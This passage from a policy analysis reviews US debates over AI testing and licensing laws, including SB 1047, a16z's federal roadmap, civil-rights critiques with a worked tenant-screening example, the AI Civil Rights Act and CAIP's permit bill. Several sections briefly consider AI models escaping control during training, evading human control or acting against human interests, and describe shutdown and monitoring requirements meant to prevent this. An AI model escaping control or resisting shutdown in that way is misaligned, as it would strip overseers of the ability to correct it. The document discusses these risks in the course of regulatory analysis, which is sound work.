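Altman and Amodei had both told senators that the science of testing was unfinished. Opponents of SB 1047 argued that this was a reason not to legislate. Andreessen Horowitz pointed to the lack of standard safety metrics and benchmarks, without which neither auditors nor companies would know what counted as passing. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, said in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties, but plenty that AI was already spreading misinformation and discrimination.

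Wiener answered that biological risk was no longer science fiction. He cited the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, who expected that advanced models would soon be able to create novel pathogens. In July 2024, NIST had published a detailed draft on managing misuse, and Wiener said his bill could follow such guidance as it improved. He wrote that legislators would never pass anything if they waited until the standards were completely clear. *Setting the Record Straight*, a rebuttal published on Wiener's website for the bill, adds that many top developers had already promised the White House that they would do this kind of testing.

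Those promises show that developers can run tests, but they don't define a passing result, which a licensing agency would need for every model. Under SB 1047, the developer would have judged its own results, and a court might later have considered whether it had taken reasonable care. Courts routinely consider that question for other products, often without an official standard for passing.

The immaturity of testing is therefore the best argument against a government veto over releases, but a weaker argument against requiring companies to test. With or without a law, companies will keep deciding whether to release their models, and they have only the same imperfect tests to rely on. Requiring them to record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, as SB 1047 would have, is also one way to improve the tests.

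### The claim that developers could go to jail

Opposition to SB 1047 grew quickly in the summer of 2024, and the fiercest dispute was over whether developers could go to prison under the bill. More than 140 companies signed a Y Combinator letter against it, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*, and the startup advocacy group Engine (2024) wrote separately to Wiener.

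At that stage the bill required developers to certify their compliance to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury. Y Combinator wrote that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate" misuse. Wiener called this categorically false. Perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so an honest mistake about a model would not qualify.

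Wiener was right about Y Combinator's version, but Andreessen Horowitz had made a more careful claim. Its *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha* warned of jail for "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" to the new agency, which was possible if the misrepresentation was deliberate. In its August letter, the firm conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about purposeful conduct. But executives would have had to swear to vague estimates, such as the risk that their precautions would fail, and might have feared that a prosecutor would later call an omission willful. Their lawyers would have told them to list every conceivable danger, which would have made the certificates useless to officials.

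That was a sensible criticism of the drafting, and Wiener acted on it. His August amendments left only civil penalties for false statements and abolished the Frontier Model Division, as Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported. The claim about jail no longer applied to the bill by the time it reached the governor.

### Newsom's veto

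Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, rejected the bill on September 29 but did not accept most of the investors' case. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He objected mainly to the bill's threshold, which covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous.

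Newsom's objection conflicted with what startups wanted. The $100 million threshold was their best protection, and a law that met his objection might cover some of them. He was closer to the investors when he faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He also worried about curtailing innovation and wanted rules based on evidence about what models can do.

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener called the veto "a setback" for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations. Newsom then convened a group of experts, including the AI scholar and entrepreneur Fei-Fei Li, to study frontier models. Wiener's next bill on the subject was SB 53, which covers the publication of safety frameworks. Newsom signed it a year after the veto.

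### Microsoft joins the investors

On November 1, 2024, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its president, Brad Smith, published *AI for startups*, a joint statement with Andreessen and Horowitz. They asked for rules that focused on the "application and misuse" of technology and avoided new barriers to starting a business. They wanted regulators to protect open source and to let developers choose how to distribute their models.

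Microsoft had endorsed licenses for frontier models and data centers 18 months earlier. The joint statement does not mention licensing and includes the caveat that the two companies "might not agree on everything", so Microsoft did not formally withdraw its earlier proposal. Still, a license to train a model does not seem to count as regulating the model's application or misuse.

The statement also proposed that governments regulate only when the benefits outweigh the costs, including the cost of unnecessary bureaucracy to startups. In practice, this standard favors opponents of testing, because a company's legal bills are much easier to estimate than the value of preventing a disaster that has not happened yet.

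### Andreessen Horowitz writes its own federal plan

Wiener complained in 2024 that Andreessen Horowitz had offered no detailed proposal, and the firm published one in December 2025. By then it was also funding advocacy for its position through Leading the Future, a $100 million political network. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz Backs $100 Million Pro-AI Political Push* (2025) reported the network's launch that August.

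a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* has nine parts, starting with punishment for harmful uses of AI and protections for children. For catastrophic risks, the firm suggested that a technical federal office could "identify, test, and benchmark" capabilities relevant to national security. It named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and also the ability to evade human control. This went further than the firm's statements of 2024, and it partly answers the complaint about immature science, since a government office would help to develop the missing methods. But the plan does not oblige developers to submit their models, and it gives the office no power over a release.

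The roadmap also claims that AI creates no "net-new incremental risk" in cybersecurity, because it helps defenders as well as attackers. Both can use the same model, but they don't necessarily benefit equally, since a defender may need months to repair an old system after an attacker has found the flaw. The argument also doesn't apply to biology, where Esvelt had warned that "today we cannot defend against" the new pathogens he expected.

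The firm proposed a short transparency label of "AI model facts", like the nutrition facts on food. Developers of more powerful base models would disclose who built the model, when they released it, what period its training data covered, and its intended uses, languages and terms of service. They would not have to publish a safety plan or test results, so the proposal would require less disclosure than California's SB 53.

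The plan would also put Congress in charge of rules for model development and leave the states to police harmful uses. The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley’s Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress* reports that nearly 300 state lawmakers had already signed a letter against efforts to curtail state AI laws when the plan was released. SB 53 regulates developers, so its subject would probably fall to Congress. If Congress replaced it with the roadmap's label, the largest developers would have fewer duties than they already had in California.

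## 2023 to 2025: civil-rights groups object to a focus on catastrophic risk

Representative Lofgren wrote in her letter about SB 1047 that AI was already spreading discrimination, while evidence that it could cause mass casualties was thin. Civil-rights groups and some AI researchers had been making a similar argument since spring 2023. Most of them want compulsory testing. They object to a mandate that requires testing only for catastrophic risks, because it would leave out the systems that already help decide who gets a job, an apartment or bail.

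An early dispute was over the "pause letter" of March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited a paper co-written by Margaret Mitchell, who used to oversee ethical AI research at Google. Mitchell replied in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". She also thought the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters. Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute.

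Over the next two years the critics made four complaints, each of which needs different evidence to support it. They said that speculative harms were taking money and attention from present ones, and that companies were deciding what counted as a risk. They wanted rules to cover the smaller systems used on ordinary people as well as the largest models. They also feared that Congress would cancel state protections and put little in their place.

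### The Senate's private forums

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three other senators held nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) reconstructs the guest lists and discussions. Civil-rights leaders were among the guests. In October, a coalition letter to Congress, Advancing Justice – AAJC's *Letter Urging the Pursual of Accountable AI Legislation* (2023), welcomed the presence of "some key civil society representatives" at the first forum and asked the senators to put civil rights and consumer protection first.

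Damon Hewitt, president of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, spoke at the forum on elections. In *Written Statement of Damon T. Hewitt* (2023), he described his organization's lawsuit against two men who had used 85,000 robocalls in 2020 to scare mostly Black voters away from voting by mail. The calls cost only $1,000 to distribute. Hewitt feared that AI would let such people clone a trusted voice and target voters individually. He asked Congress to require evaluations for discrimination both before and after deployment, and to make developers liable for unsafe products.

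The eighth forum, on December 6, dealt with "doomsday scenarios". Schumer began by giving each of the 17 participants thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)", the probability they assigned to advanced AI ending in catastrophe. Janet Haven, the executive director of the research institute Data & Society, wanted the senators to spend their time on other issues. In *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023), she accepted that doomsday was a risk but called hypothetical AI threats "unprovable and unfalsifiable". She wrote that lawmakers who worried about nuclear war had seen what the bombs did to people, and that no comparable evidence existed for AI.

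This was a reasonable objection in 2023, but one of her examples is now partly out of date. She treated a machine that "finds and attacks vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure" as a thought experiment. Anthropic's Mythos can reportedly find software flaws by itself, so that part of the example is no longer hypothetical.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) raised a different problem at the last forum, which was on national security. According to Miller, only two of the 21 participants were civil-society groups, the ACLU and the Brennan Center for Justice. The ACLU warned of a "two-tiered approach", with firm safeguards for most agencies and broad exemptions for defense and intelligence. Testing for national security can easily miss this problem, because testers ask what an enemy could do with a model and may never ask whether the government's own use of it puts the wrong person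 on a watchlist.

### The roadmap and the shadow report

In May 2024 Schumer's Senate AI Working Group published its *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate*, which drew on forums with more than 150 participants. It proposed $32 billion of public money for AI research and development, and left regulation for Senate committees to consider. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil-rights organizations, first responded with a press release titled *AI Roadmap Reflects a Step Toward Bipartisanship* (2024), which added that Congress had to do more. The coalition's president, Maya Wiley, was more critical in an email quoted in Roll Call's *Senate AI road map potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024), calling the roadmap "scant on details", especially on guardrails.

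Five days after the Leadership Conference's press release, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and 52 other organizations and advocates published a rival "shadow report", according to EPIC (2024). Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024) sorts 206 pieces of evidence into eleven subjects, including racial justice, immigration, labor, privacy and climate. The report declines to analyze the roadmap in depth and calls it "futile" to engage with a process that, in its view, had catered to corporations. It counts 41% of the forum participants as affiliated with the tech industry. It also quotes the law professor Spencer Overton, who found the word "innovation" in the roadmap 28 times and "bias" three times, twice in an appendix.

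The shadow report mainly criticizes industry influence, and its executive summary does not blame AI safety advocates. It names Musk, Altman and Andreessen among the "most self-serving voices" at the forums, although Musk had signed the pause letter and Altman had asked for licensing, which Andreessen had attacked. The contributors cared less about these disagreements than that each man had a commercial stake.

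This complaint about who defines the risk is stronger as a point about access than about companies' motives. Some critics suspect companies of emphasizing catastrophic risk to avoid rules about today's products. But the computer scientist Stuart Russell told Miller that the participants at the doomsday forum who put their p(doom) at zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. Russell was not neutral, since he was a prominent signatory of the pause letter, but his account is hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry as a whole was exaggerating the danger.

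In a statement about the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation*, the critics wrote that companies must not "assign and mark their own homework". They argued that regulators and researchers should set the terms on which independent evaluators get access, and that the evidence of harm already justified "mandatory transparency and testing".

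AI Now's directors, Kak and Myers West, went further when they responded to the Senate roadmap. They wanted companies to demonstrate that products are safe before releasing them. Altman had suggested the same burden of proof for the most capable models, but they did not limit it to those. The civil-rights critique may therefore not be a softer alternative to licensing.

### A tool that no frontier test would examine

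The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Civil Society Letter to Secretary Raimondo* (2024) asked the Commerce Department in March 2024 to keep a view of AI safety that covers "the entire range of algorithmic harms". The signatories included the ACLU, AI Now, Mozilla and Public Citizen, according to Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024). A threshold based on computing power cannot cover that whole range, because an ordinary office computer can train a tool that scores rental applications, at a tiny fraction of SB 1047's cost threshold.

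Suppose a property company runs such a tool on 100 applicants from each of two racial groups, and it accepts 30 from one group and 50 from the other. The ratio of the acceptance rates is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. Under the "four-fifths" benchmark used in employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning of possible discrimination, so a hiring tool with these results would need investigation. A biological or cyber test would not reveal this disparity, because the tool cannot provide information about pathogens or write an exploit.

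The number of applicants matters too. If the tool accepted both groups at the same rate, a gap this large would appear by chance less than 1% of the time with 100 applicants in each group, but about 20% of the time with 20 in each group (6 accepted against 10). A small landlord could therefore use a discriminatory tool for years without enough data to notice, while the tool's developer might notice within weeks by pooling results from many landlords.

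Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that discrimination is already illegal, telling Miller that existing laws "did not disappear" when AI entered the process. This is true, but a rejected tenant sees only their own rejection, not the acceptance rates of two groups. *AI Civil Rights Act*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law promoting the bill of that name, argues that people often don't know a system has harmed them until it is too late.

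### The AI Civil Rights Act

Senator Ed Markey and Representative Yvette Clarke, both Democrats, reintroduced the *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) on December 2, 2025. The bill is the fullest statement of the testing these groups want. It has no compute threshold and covers any algorithm that makes or materially helps to make a "consequential" decision about matters such as employment, housing, credit, health care, policing or government benefits.

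The duties fall on both the developer of a system and the "deployer", meaning the business that uses it:

| Stage | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before release or use | Judge whether harm is plausible and, if so, hire an independent auditor | The same, for its own intended use |
| Every year afterwards | Review deployers' findings and compare real performance with the earlier tests | Look for harm and, if there is any, hire an independent auditor |
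| Within 30 days of a full evaluation or assessment | Send it to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and publish a summary | The same |

The auditor must not have helped build or use the system, and must have no financial interest in the company beyond the audit fee. The audit covers the training data, the test results for different demographic groups and ways to reduce harm. The company must then certify that the system is unlikely to cause harm or an unjustified disparity.

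Because the tenant-screening tool's ratio is 0.6, the company would have to show that its method was necessary for a legitimate purpose, such as avoiding unpaid rent. Even then, the disparity would be unjustified if another method could serve that purpose with a smaller gap. Suppose the tool counts eviction cases that courts later dismissed. If ignoring those cases raised the first group's acceptances from 30 to 42, without changing the second group's acceptances or the amount of unpaid rent, the ratio would rise to 0.84 and the company could no longer defend the original version.

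Of the five degrees of obligation, the bill is closest to mandatory evaluation without a veto, because the FTC would receive the audits but would not approve releases. The certificate makes the requirement somewhat stronger, since a company could not honestly sign it if its auditor predicted discrimination.

The bill's first step is weak because the company itself decides whether harm is plausible. If it finds no plausible harm, it sends the FTC a record of its reasoning and needs no auditor. AI Now's warning about companies assessing themselves applies here too. The FTC could reduce this weakness through the rules it would have to write within two years, which would specify what companies must consider.

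The bill also sets no minimum size for a deployer, so a landlord with one building could have to pay for an audit of a tool that thousands of others also use. The investors' argument about fixed costs is much stronger against this bill than against SB 1047. One building would also have too few applicants for an audit to detect most disparities. It would make more sense to put most of the testing on developers, and the bill partly does this by having deployers send developers summaries of the yearly assessments.

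A frontier model could fall under the bill if its developer should expect people to use it for consequential decisions, such as ranking job applicants. The audit would still cover only discrimination, coercion and violations of constitutional rights. It would not show whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, nor would a test for that ability show whether a screening tool is biased.

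### Whether catastrophic risk crowds out other harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the claim that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

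One group read five headlines and opening texts describing AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how large their impact would be. Only the June study asked for all three.

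The existential headlines worked, in the sense that they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen:

| Rating of immediate harms | Effect of existential headlines, first study to ask | Effect in the June study |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | +0.12, not significant after correction |
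| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42, just short of significant after correction | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |

The correction accounts for the number of hypotheses tested, since some results will look significant by chance. Only the fall of 0.42 supports the distraction claim, and the larger June study did not reproduce it. Participants in every group were still more worried about AI's ability to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

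The experiments are fairly good evidence about public opinion, although reading five headlines once is not equivalent to following years of news coverage. They are much weaker evidence about government, because a survey participant can give both kinds of harm high ratings, while an agency with ten testers has to decide how many to assign to each. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, concludes that the experiments count against the idea that individuals are simply distracted, but leave open how a focus on catastrophic risk affects funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

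There is little evidence that funding for AI safety research has drawn money away from work on AI's present harms. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) notes that Open Philanthropy, a large funder, had directed $336 million to AI safety research. But Open Philanthropy also funded causes such as global health and farm animal welfare, and might otherwise have spent the money on those.

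How Congress spent its time is easier to examine. One of Schumer's nine forums was about doomsday scenarios, while others dealt with the workforce, elections, privacy and liability. Congress then passed neither a civil-rights law for AI nor a testing mandate for frontier models. If anything pushed civil rights aside in the roadmap, it was more likely the promotion of American AI than the fear of extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, similarly argues that the success of ChatGPT explains the surge of investment in AI more simply than talk about existential risk does.

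CAISI is the best example of a focus on catastrophic risk crowding out work on bias, though the evidence is mixed. None of the example risks on its official page concerns bias. Tech Policy Press' *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable Tech Innovators* describes the change from the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI as a shift to a "pro-innovation, national security lens". Showing that bias work was displaced would require figures for the unit's staff and spending on bias before and after January 2025, which a list of priorities does not provide.

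The cause of any change is also uncertain. President Trump's administration opposes diversity programs for reasons unrelated to biological weapons. In April 2026 the National Fair Housing Alliance objected to a federal contract clause that would require AI tools to be free of what the government considers ideology, including "Diversity, Equity and Inclusion". In *Civil Rights Standards Are Mandatory in a Federal AI Policy* (2026), the group asked instead for a civil-rights standard and mandatory bias audits. An administration that wrote such a clause would probably have cut back on bias testing even if nobody had worried about catastrophe.

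Britain is a clearer example, because American politics had less to do with the decision there. When its AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in early 2025, the new body stated that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would study the "most serious risks". This shows that a government can rank the two subjects against each other when it sets up a testing office, which was the concern raised in the March 2024 letter.

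### State laws that already require tests

In June 2025, while Congress was considering a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws, the Leadership Conference organized a letter against it, which Color Of Change, the NAACP and Public Citizen also signed. Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025) reports that the groups pointed to laws in Colorado, Washington and Virginia that require independent testing or accuracy standards for facial recognition. Without those protections, they warned, officials could use untested systems on the public and arrest innocent people.

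The moratorium would therefore have removed some of the few AI testing requirements that Americans already had. In July the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. Public Citizen's *Congress Must Reject Deregulation and Pass Enforceable Federal Protections* says the moratorium would have left "no meaningful federal regime in place". Markey and Clarke took the opposite approach to the moratorium and presented their bill as a floor for states to build on, according to Whitford's *US Democrats condemn state regulation preemption at AI civil rights bill relaunch* (2025).

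### Requiring both kinds of test

Few of these groups reject tests for catastrophic risk. According to the March 2024 letter, novel risks deserve "some attention", as long as this does not come at the expense of existing harms. Haven went further and argued that one culture of testing could address both novel risks and existing harms. She told the doomsday forum that the simplest way to take unknown risks seriously was to mandate "rigorous testing, evaluation, and reporting regimes". She cited researchers who had learned what generative AI could do with poisons and biological weapons because they were able to test it.

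Some safety advocates took a similar position. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter, responded to the Senate roadmap with *Vision into Action*. It asked Congress to hold AI systems in each field to that field's legal standards and to require tests for the most powerful systems. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk asked why people shouldn't care about both short- and long-term risks. Consumer groups and safety advocates wrote to the Senate together in September 2026.

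Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety* argues that putting both camps under the heading of "safe AI" may be smart politics but could narrow the agenda. President Biden's 2023 order included provisions on housing, work and education alongside the reporting duty for large models, so both parts ended when President Trump revoked it. The shadow report's contributors went beyond testing and asked the government to suspend AI in policing and immigration enforcement until the systems met essential safeguards.

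The two kinds of test also need different people and information. A biological test needs the model and biologists the government trusts with dangerous knowledge. A test of a screening tool needs data on a landlord's applicants and some way to learn or estimate their race, which the developer may not have. A single office would struggle to do both well. The AI Civil Rights Act would send its audits to the FTC, while CAISI remains in the Commerce Department. Using separate agencies would make it harder to divert money from bias audits to biosecurity, although both agencies would still depend on Congress for their budgets.

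## 2024 to spring 2026: safety advocates write model laws and endorse bills

Congress discussed AI licensing in 2023 without a draft law to work from. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran a small lobbying group called the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), later wrote that the AI safety movement had wasted this opportunity because it had neither a concrete policy to offer nor a network to promote one. On April 9, 2024, CAIP published a full draft, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. CAIP's *Release* (2024) lists permits, monitoring of AI hardware, new liability rules and emergency powers among the draft's provisions. The draft shows what a licensing agency might do in more detail than the few sentences on licensing that Altman had given senators.

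### Four tiers of concern

The bill would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration and sorted AI systems into tiers. The table is based on *RTFB*, in which the AI blogger thezvi went through the bill section by section.

| Tier | Which systems | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | Under 10^24 operations in the final training run | Nothing |
| Medium concern | At least 10^24 operations, if no higher tier applies | Register the training plan and test the model every month |
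| High concern | Any system with a capability that could pose a major security risk, or at or very near the frontier | Get separate permits for the hardware, the training, the model's parameters and the release |
| Extremely high concern | The agency would write a definition within 12 months | The agency would write release rules within 30 months |

The medium tier began at 10^24 operations, a hundredth of SB 1047's threshold. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, training a model at the bottom of the tier would cost about $1 million, which many startups could afford. Their duties would have been light unless a model did better than expected. A developer whose model scored 80% on any of the bill's listed benchmarks would have had to stop training and report to the agency, because the model would then have counted as high-concern.

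Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained that the bill would regulate even weather forecasting. Green-Lowe, in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, replied that the bill exempted such systems. By thezvi's account, their developers would still have had to fill in a form of less than two pages, which is a small burden but not quite an exemption.

### One model's path to a permit

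A company that wanted to train a general-purpose model as good as the best on the market would first need a permit for its particular collection of chips, because the model would be high-concern from the start. The company would have to show how it checked the identity of customers who used the chips and how it protected the chips from hackers and thieves.

To get the training permit, the company would have to state the most capable system it intended to build and explain why that would be safe. It would also need a theory of how the model's abilities would develop and a plan in case the theory proved wrong, including a complete halt. The application would cover the computing budget, the schedule and protection against the model escaping during training. A third permit would let the company keep the resulting parameters if it could prevent their theft.

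The company would apply for the last permit after finishing the model. It would submit plans to monitor the model and shut it down, along with evidence that the model was "robustly aligned", meaning that it reliably did what its developers intended. The agency would also consider whether the model could copy itself, speed up AI research or help with biological weapons and hacking.

Three officials chosen at random would judge each application within 60 days, with help from private technical evaluators. The decisions could take 120 days in total if a company applied for the first three permits together and the fourth after training, or 240 days if it applied for them one at a time. The bill allowed for the possibility that the agency would lack the staff to meet its deadline. The agency's senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier developer in the previous three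 years, which would have made them more independent but harder to recruit.

The officials would score the application on factors including insurance, the company's record of forecasting its models' capabilities, and its reputation. The bill set no passing score. thezvi supported permits in principle but worried that a company could spend a fortune on a model without knowing what approval required, and that the agency could favor insiders. The investors' argument about regulatory capture is much stronger against this bill than against SB 1047, because a newcomer has no reputation to score.

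A company denied approval could appeal to a standing board, which could consider the case afresh, and then to the courts. thezvi thought this was backwards because only the company got several chances, even though approving a dangerous model by mistake would be worse than delaying a safe one. But appeals seem hard to avoid when officials can count an applicant's reputation against it, since a company would otherwise have little protection from a panel that rejected it out of dislike.

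An open-weight developer would have found it very hard to get the last permit because it can't monitor copies of its model or shut them down. The bill directed officials to weigh the benefits of openness fairly and exempted open-source developers from application fees, but neither provision would help a developer prove that it could withdraw its model.

### Asking for tests that did not exist

Opponents of SB 1047 complained that the science of testing was unfinished, and that complaint applied with more force to CAIP's bill. No accepted test for robust alignment existed in 2024, yet the agency was supposed to consider whether an extremely high-concern system came with mathematical proofs that it was robustly aligned. thezvi concluded that such a system could not meet the bill's conditions and that the extremely high-concern tier was in effect a ban until better methods arrived.

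CAIP's solution was to let the agency write the criteria and update them at least yearly. That would have kept the rules current, but a company could have bought its chips under one set of criteria and applied for release under another. A coherent reply is that nobody should release a very powerful model if nobody can show it is safe, but that is an argument for a temporary ban on such models. Anyone who accepts it should say so instead of promising developers a test they can pass.

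### Emergencies, penalties and the courts

In an emergency, the government could have suspended permits, seized a model's parameters, restricted access to hardware or stopped frontier development. Green-Lowe told Reason that these powers would lapse after two months without the president's approval. With that approval, according to thezvi, an emergency could last up to a year, and longer only if Congress agreed. Green-Lowe argued that a government without a plan might hesitate while a model was escaping control, or overreact to a small threat by nationalizing all advanced AI.

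Developers would have owed the public a duty of care and faced strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, with an exception for honest errors. They could not have argued in their defense that the model was open source or that nobody had foreseen its misalignment. The criminal penalties were less well designed, because they gave a company that expected to be refused a permit a reason not to apply. Training a model after the agency had refused a permit would have been a felony punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison, while using or improving a frontier model without a permit would have been a misdemeanor.

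The most questionable provisions limited oversight of the agency. Courts could weaken a rule that tightened the criteria only if clear and convincing evidence showed that doing so was safe or that the agency had exceeded its authority. If Congress struck down a rule, the agency could issue another that changed one important threshold by 20%, and the law would treat it as a different rule. For example, if Congress rejected a threshold of 10^25 operations, the agency could replace it with 8 × 10^24, which was stricter.

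Chilson called the bill the most authoritarian technology legislation he had ever read. Even thezvi, who liked most of it, wanted the 20% provision removed. In the comments on *RTFB* at the forum LessWrong, one reader called the rulemaking section a "one-way ratchet" and estimated that the bill contained at least 50 measures without precedent in federal law. Another complained that the bill had no plan for other countries, where developers could build the same systems without permits. CAIP held that international agreements would be easier to negotiate once the United States had shown it was serious.

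### A smaller agency, and no money

The Center for AI Policy (2025) released a much narrower version in April 2025 that covered only developers of general-purpose systems who spent at least $1 billion on training. Independent auditors would check that a model had adequate safeguards against catastrophe, and a new federal office would review the audit before issuing a permit. This was still a licensing system, but Green-Lowe described it as more Republican-friendly because it relied less on bureaucracy.

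He combined private audits with a government veto because outside evaluators depended on companies' goodwill, and so often got only a preliminary version of a model and too little time to test it. If the government could block a release after a poor audit, companies would have to give auditors better access. He seems right about access, but it is less clear that auditors would be frank if developers could choose and pay them. The federal office would need enough experts to notice when they weren't.

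Green-Lowe also answered the argument that testing would help China. He thought it very unlikely that "three extra weeks" of testing would decide the race, and he expected the bill's security rules for data centers to slow the flow of American technology to China. Three weeks is a reasonable estimate for a test, but the 2024 bill had allowed 60 days to decide on each permit.

CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional offices, but no member of Congress introduced either version. CAIP also endorsed about a dozen less ambitious bills written by others. One was the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which Senator Mitt Romney and colleagues introduced in December 2024 to reduce the risk that frontier models would help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. Green-Lowe complained that the bill did nothing about models that might act against human interests on their own. In mid-2025,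 Kraus announced in CAIP's newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*, that the group was closing for lack of funding.

CAIP's failure is also relevant to the common criticism that a small circle of wealthy donors pays for AI safety advocacy. The circle is small. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported CAIP, the youth-led group Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Open Philanthropy recommended a large grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made a very large donation to the Future of Life Institute, which also gave money to Encode.

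This funding is a good reason to doubt that the groups speak for a broad public. It is weaker evidence that donors dictated their proposals, since groups with the same donor asked for quite different laws, and the one with the most ambitious bill ran out of money. The donors also did not outspend the industry on lobbying by much, if at all. Green-Lowe noted that Meta alone spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, while CAIP never had more than ten full-time employees. The donors' influence is easier to see in the choice of subject. They paid for work on catastrophic risk, a focus that civil-rights groups had complained about.

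### From published safety plans to a ban

Other safety advocates wanted different laws, some weaker than CAIP's and some stronger. In June 2024 the Future of Life Institute asked Congress to require safety audits by the government or government-accredited auditors, who could prohibit a model's release. It wanted the law to cover any model that crossed at least one of several thresholds, so a model that was cheap to train could still be covered. This would have partly answered Newsom's objection to SB 1047.

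Encode and the Secure AI Project worked mainly on state laws. Encode co-sponsored SB 1047, and after Newsom's veto both groups co-sponsored SB 53, which required developers to publish safety plans and had a better chance of passing. The Secure AI Project also worked with the sponsors of New York's RAISE Act. Green-Lowe doubted that state laws would last, because Congress could override them, but the two groups won binding laws and CAIP did not.

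The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also co-sponsored SB 1047. By 2025 it focused mainly on the security of AI chips, including ways to verify the location of exported chips. These measures could keep chips from smugglers but would not test whether an American model was dangerous.

Some groups wanted to stop development. PauseAI US campaigned for a treaty against building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human abilities) or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds them) until people know how to control it. ControlAI also wanted to prohibit superintelligence, but its proposals for American lawmakers included a regulator to license frontier developers. It suggested that company fees could fund the regulator, as industry fees help fund the Food and Drug Administration.

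| Group | Main request | Nearest degree of obligation |
|---|---|---|
| CAIP | A permit for each frontier model | 5 |
| Future of Life Institute | Audits, with authority to prohibit a release | 4 |
| ARI | Funding for NIST, and later compulsory testing | 2, then 3 or higher |
| Encode and the Secure AI Project | State laws on published safety plans | 1, though SB 1047 was closer to 3 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Chip security | Outside the scale |
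| ControlAI | Licenses, and a ban on superintelligence | 5, plus a prohibition |
| PauseAI US | A treaty to halt development | Beyond the scale |

Those who wanted testing and those who wanted a halt disagreed mainly about when the danger begins. Testing a model before release is too late if it can escape or do harm while its developer is still training it or using it internally. CAIP tried to address this with training permits in 2024, but its 2025 announcement described only deployment permits.

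The other disagreement was about politics. Green-Lowe thought an enforceable global moratorium would probably protect people better than audits, but congressional staff were willing to discuss audits, whereas they responded to the idea of a moratorium with "blank stares" and ended the meeting. He added that CAIP's bill would give the government the experts and the information about chips it would need to impose a pause later. Opponents could fairly reply that this made licensing a step toward a pause, even if CAIP was not asking for one.

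### Support for the AI Risk Evaluation Act

On September 29, 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of advanced AI to submit their systems to the Energy Department before release for tests of weaponization and loss of control. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* puts the minimum fine for noncompliance at $1 million a day.

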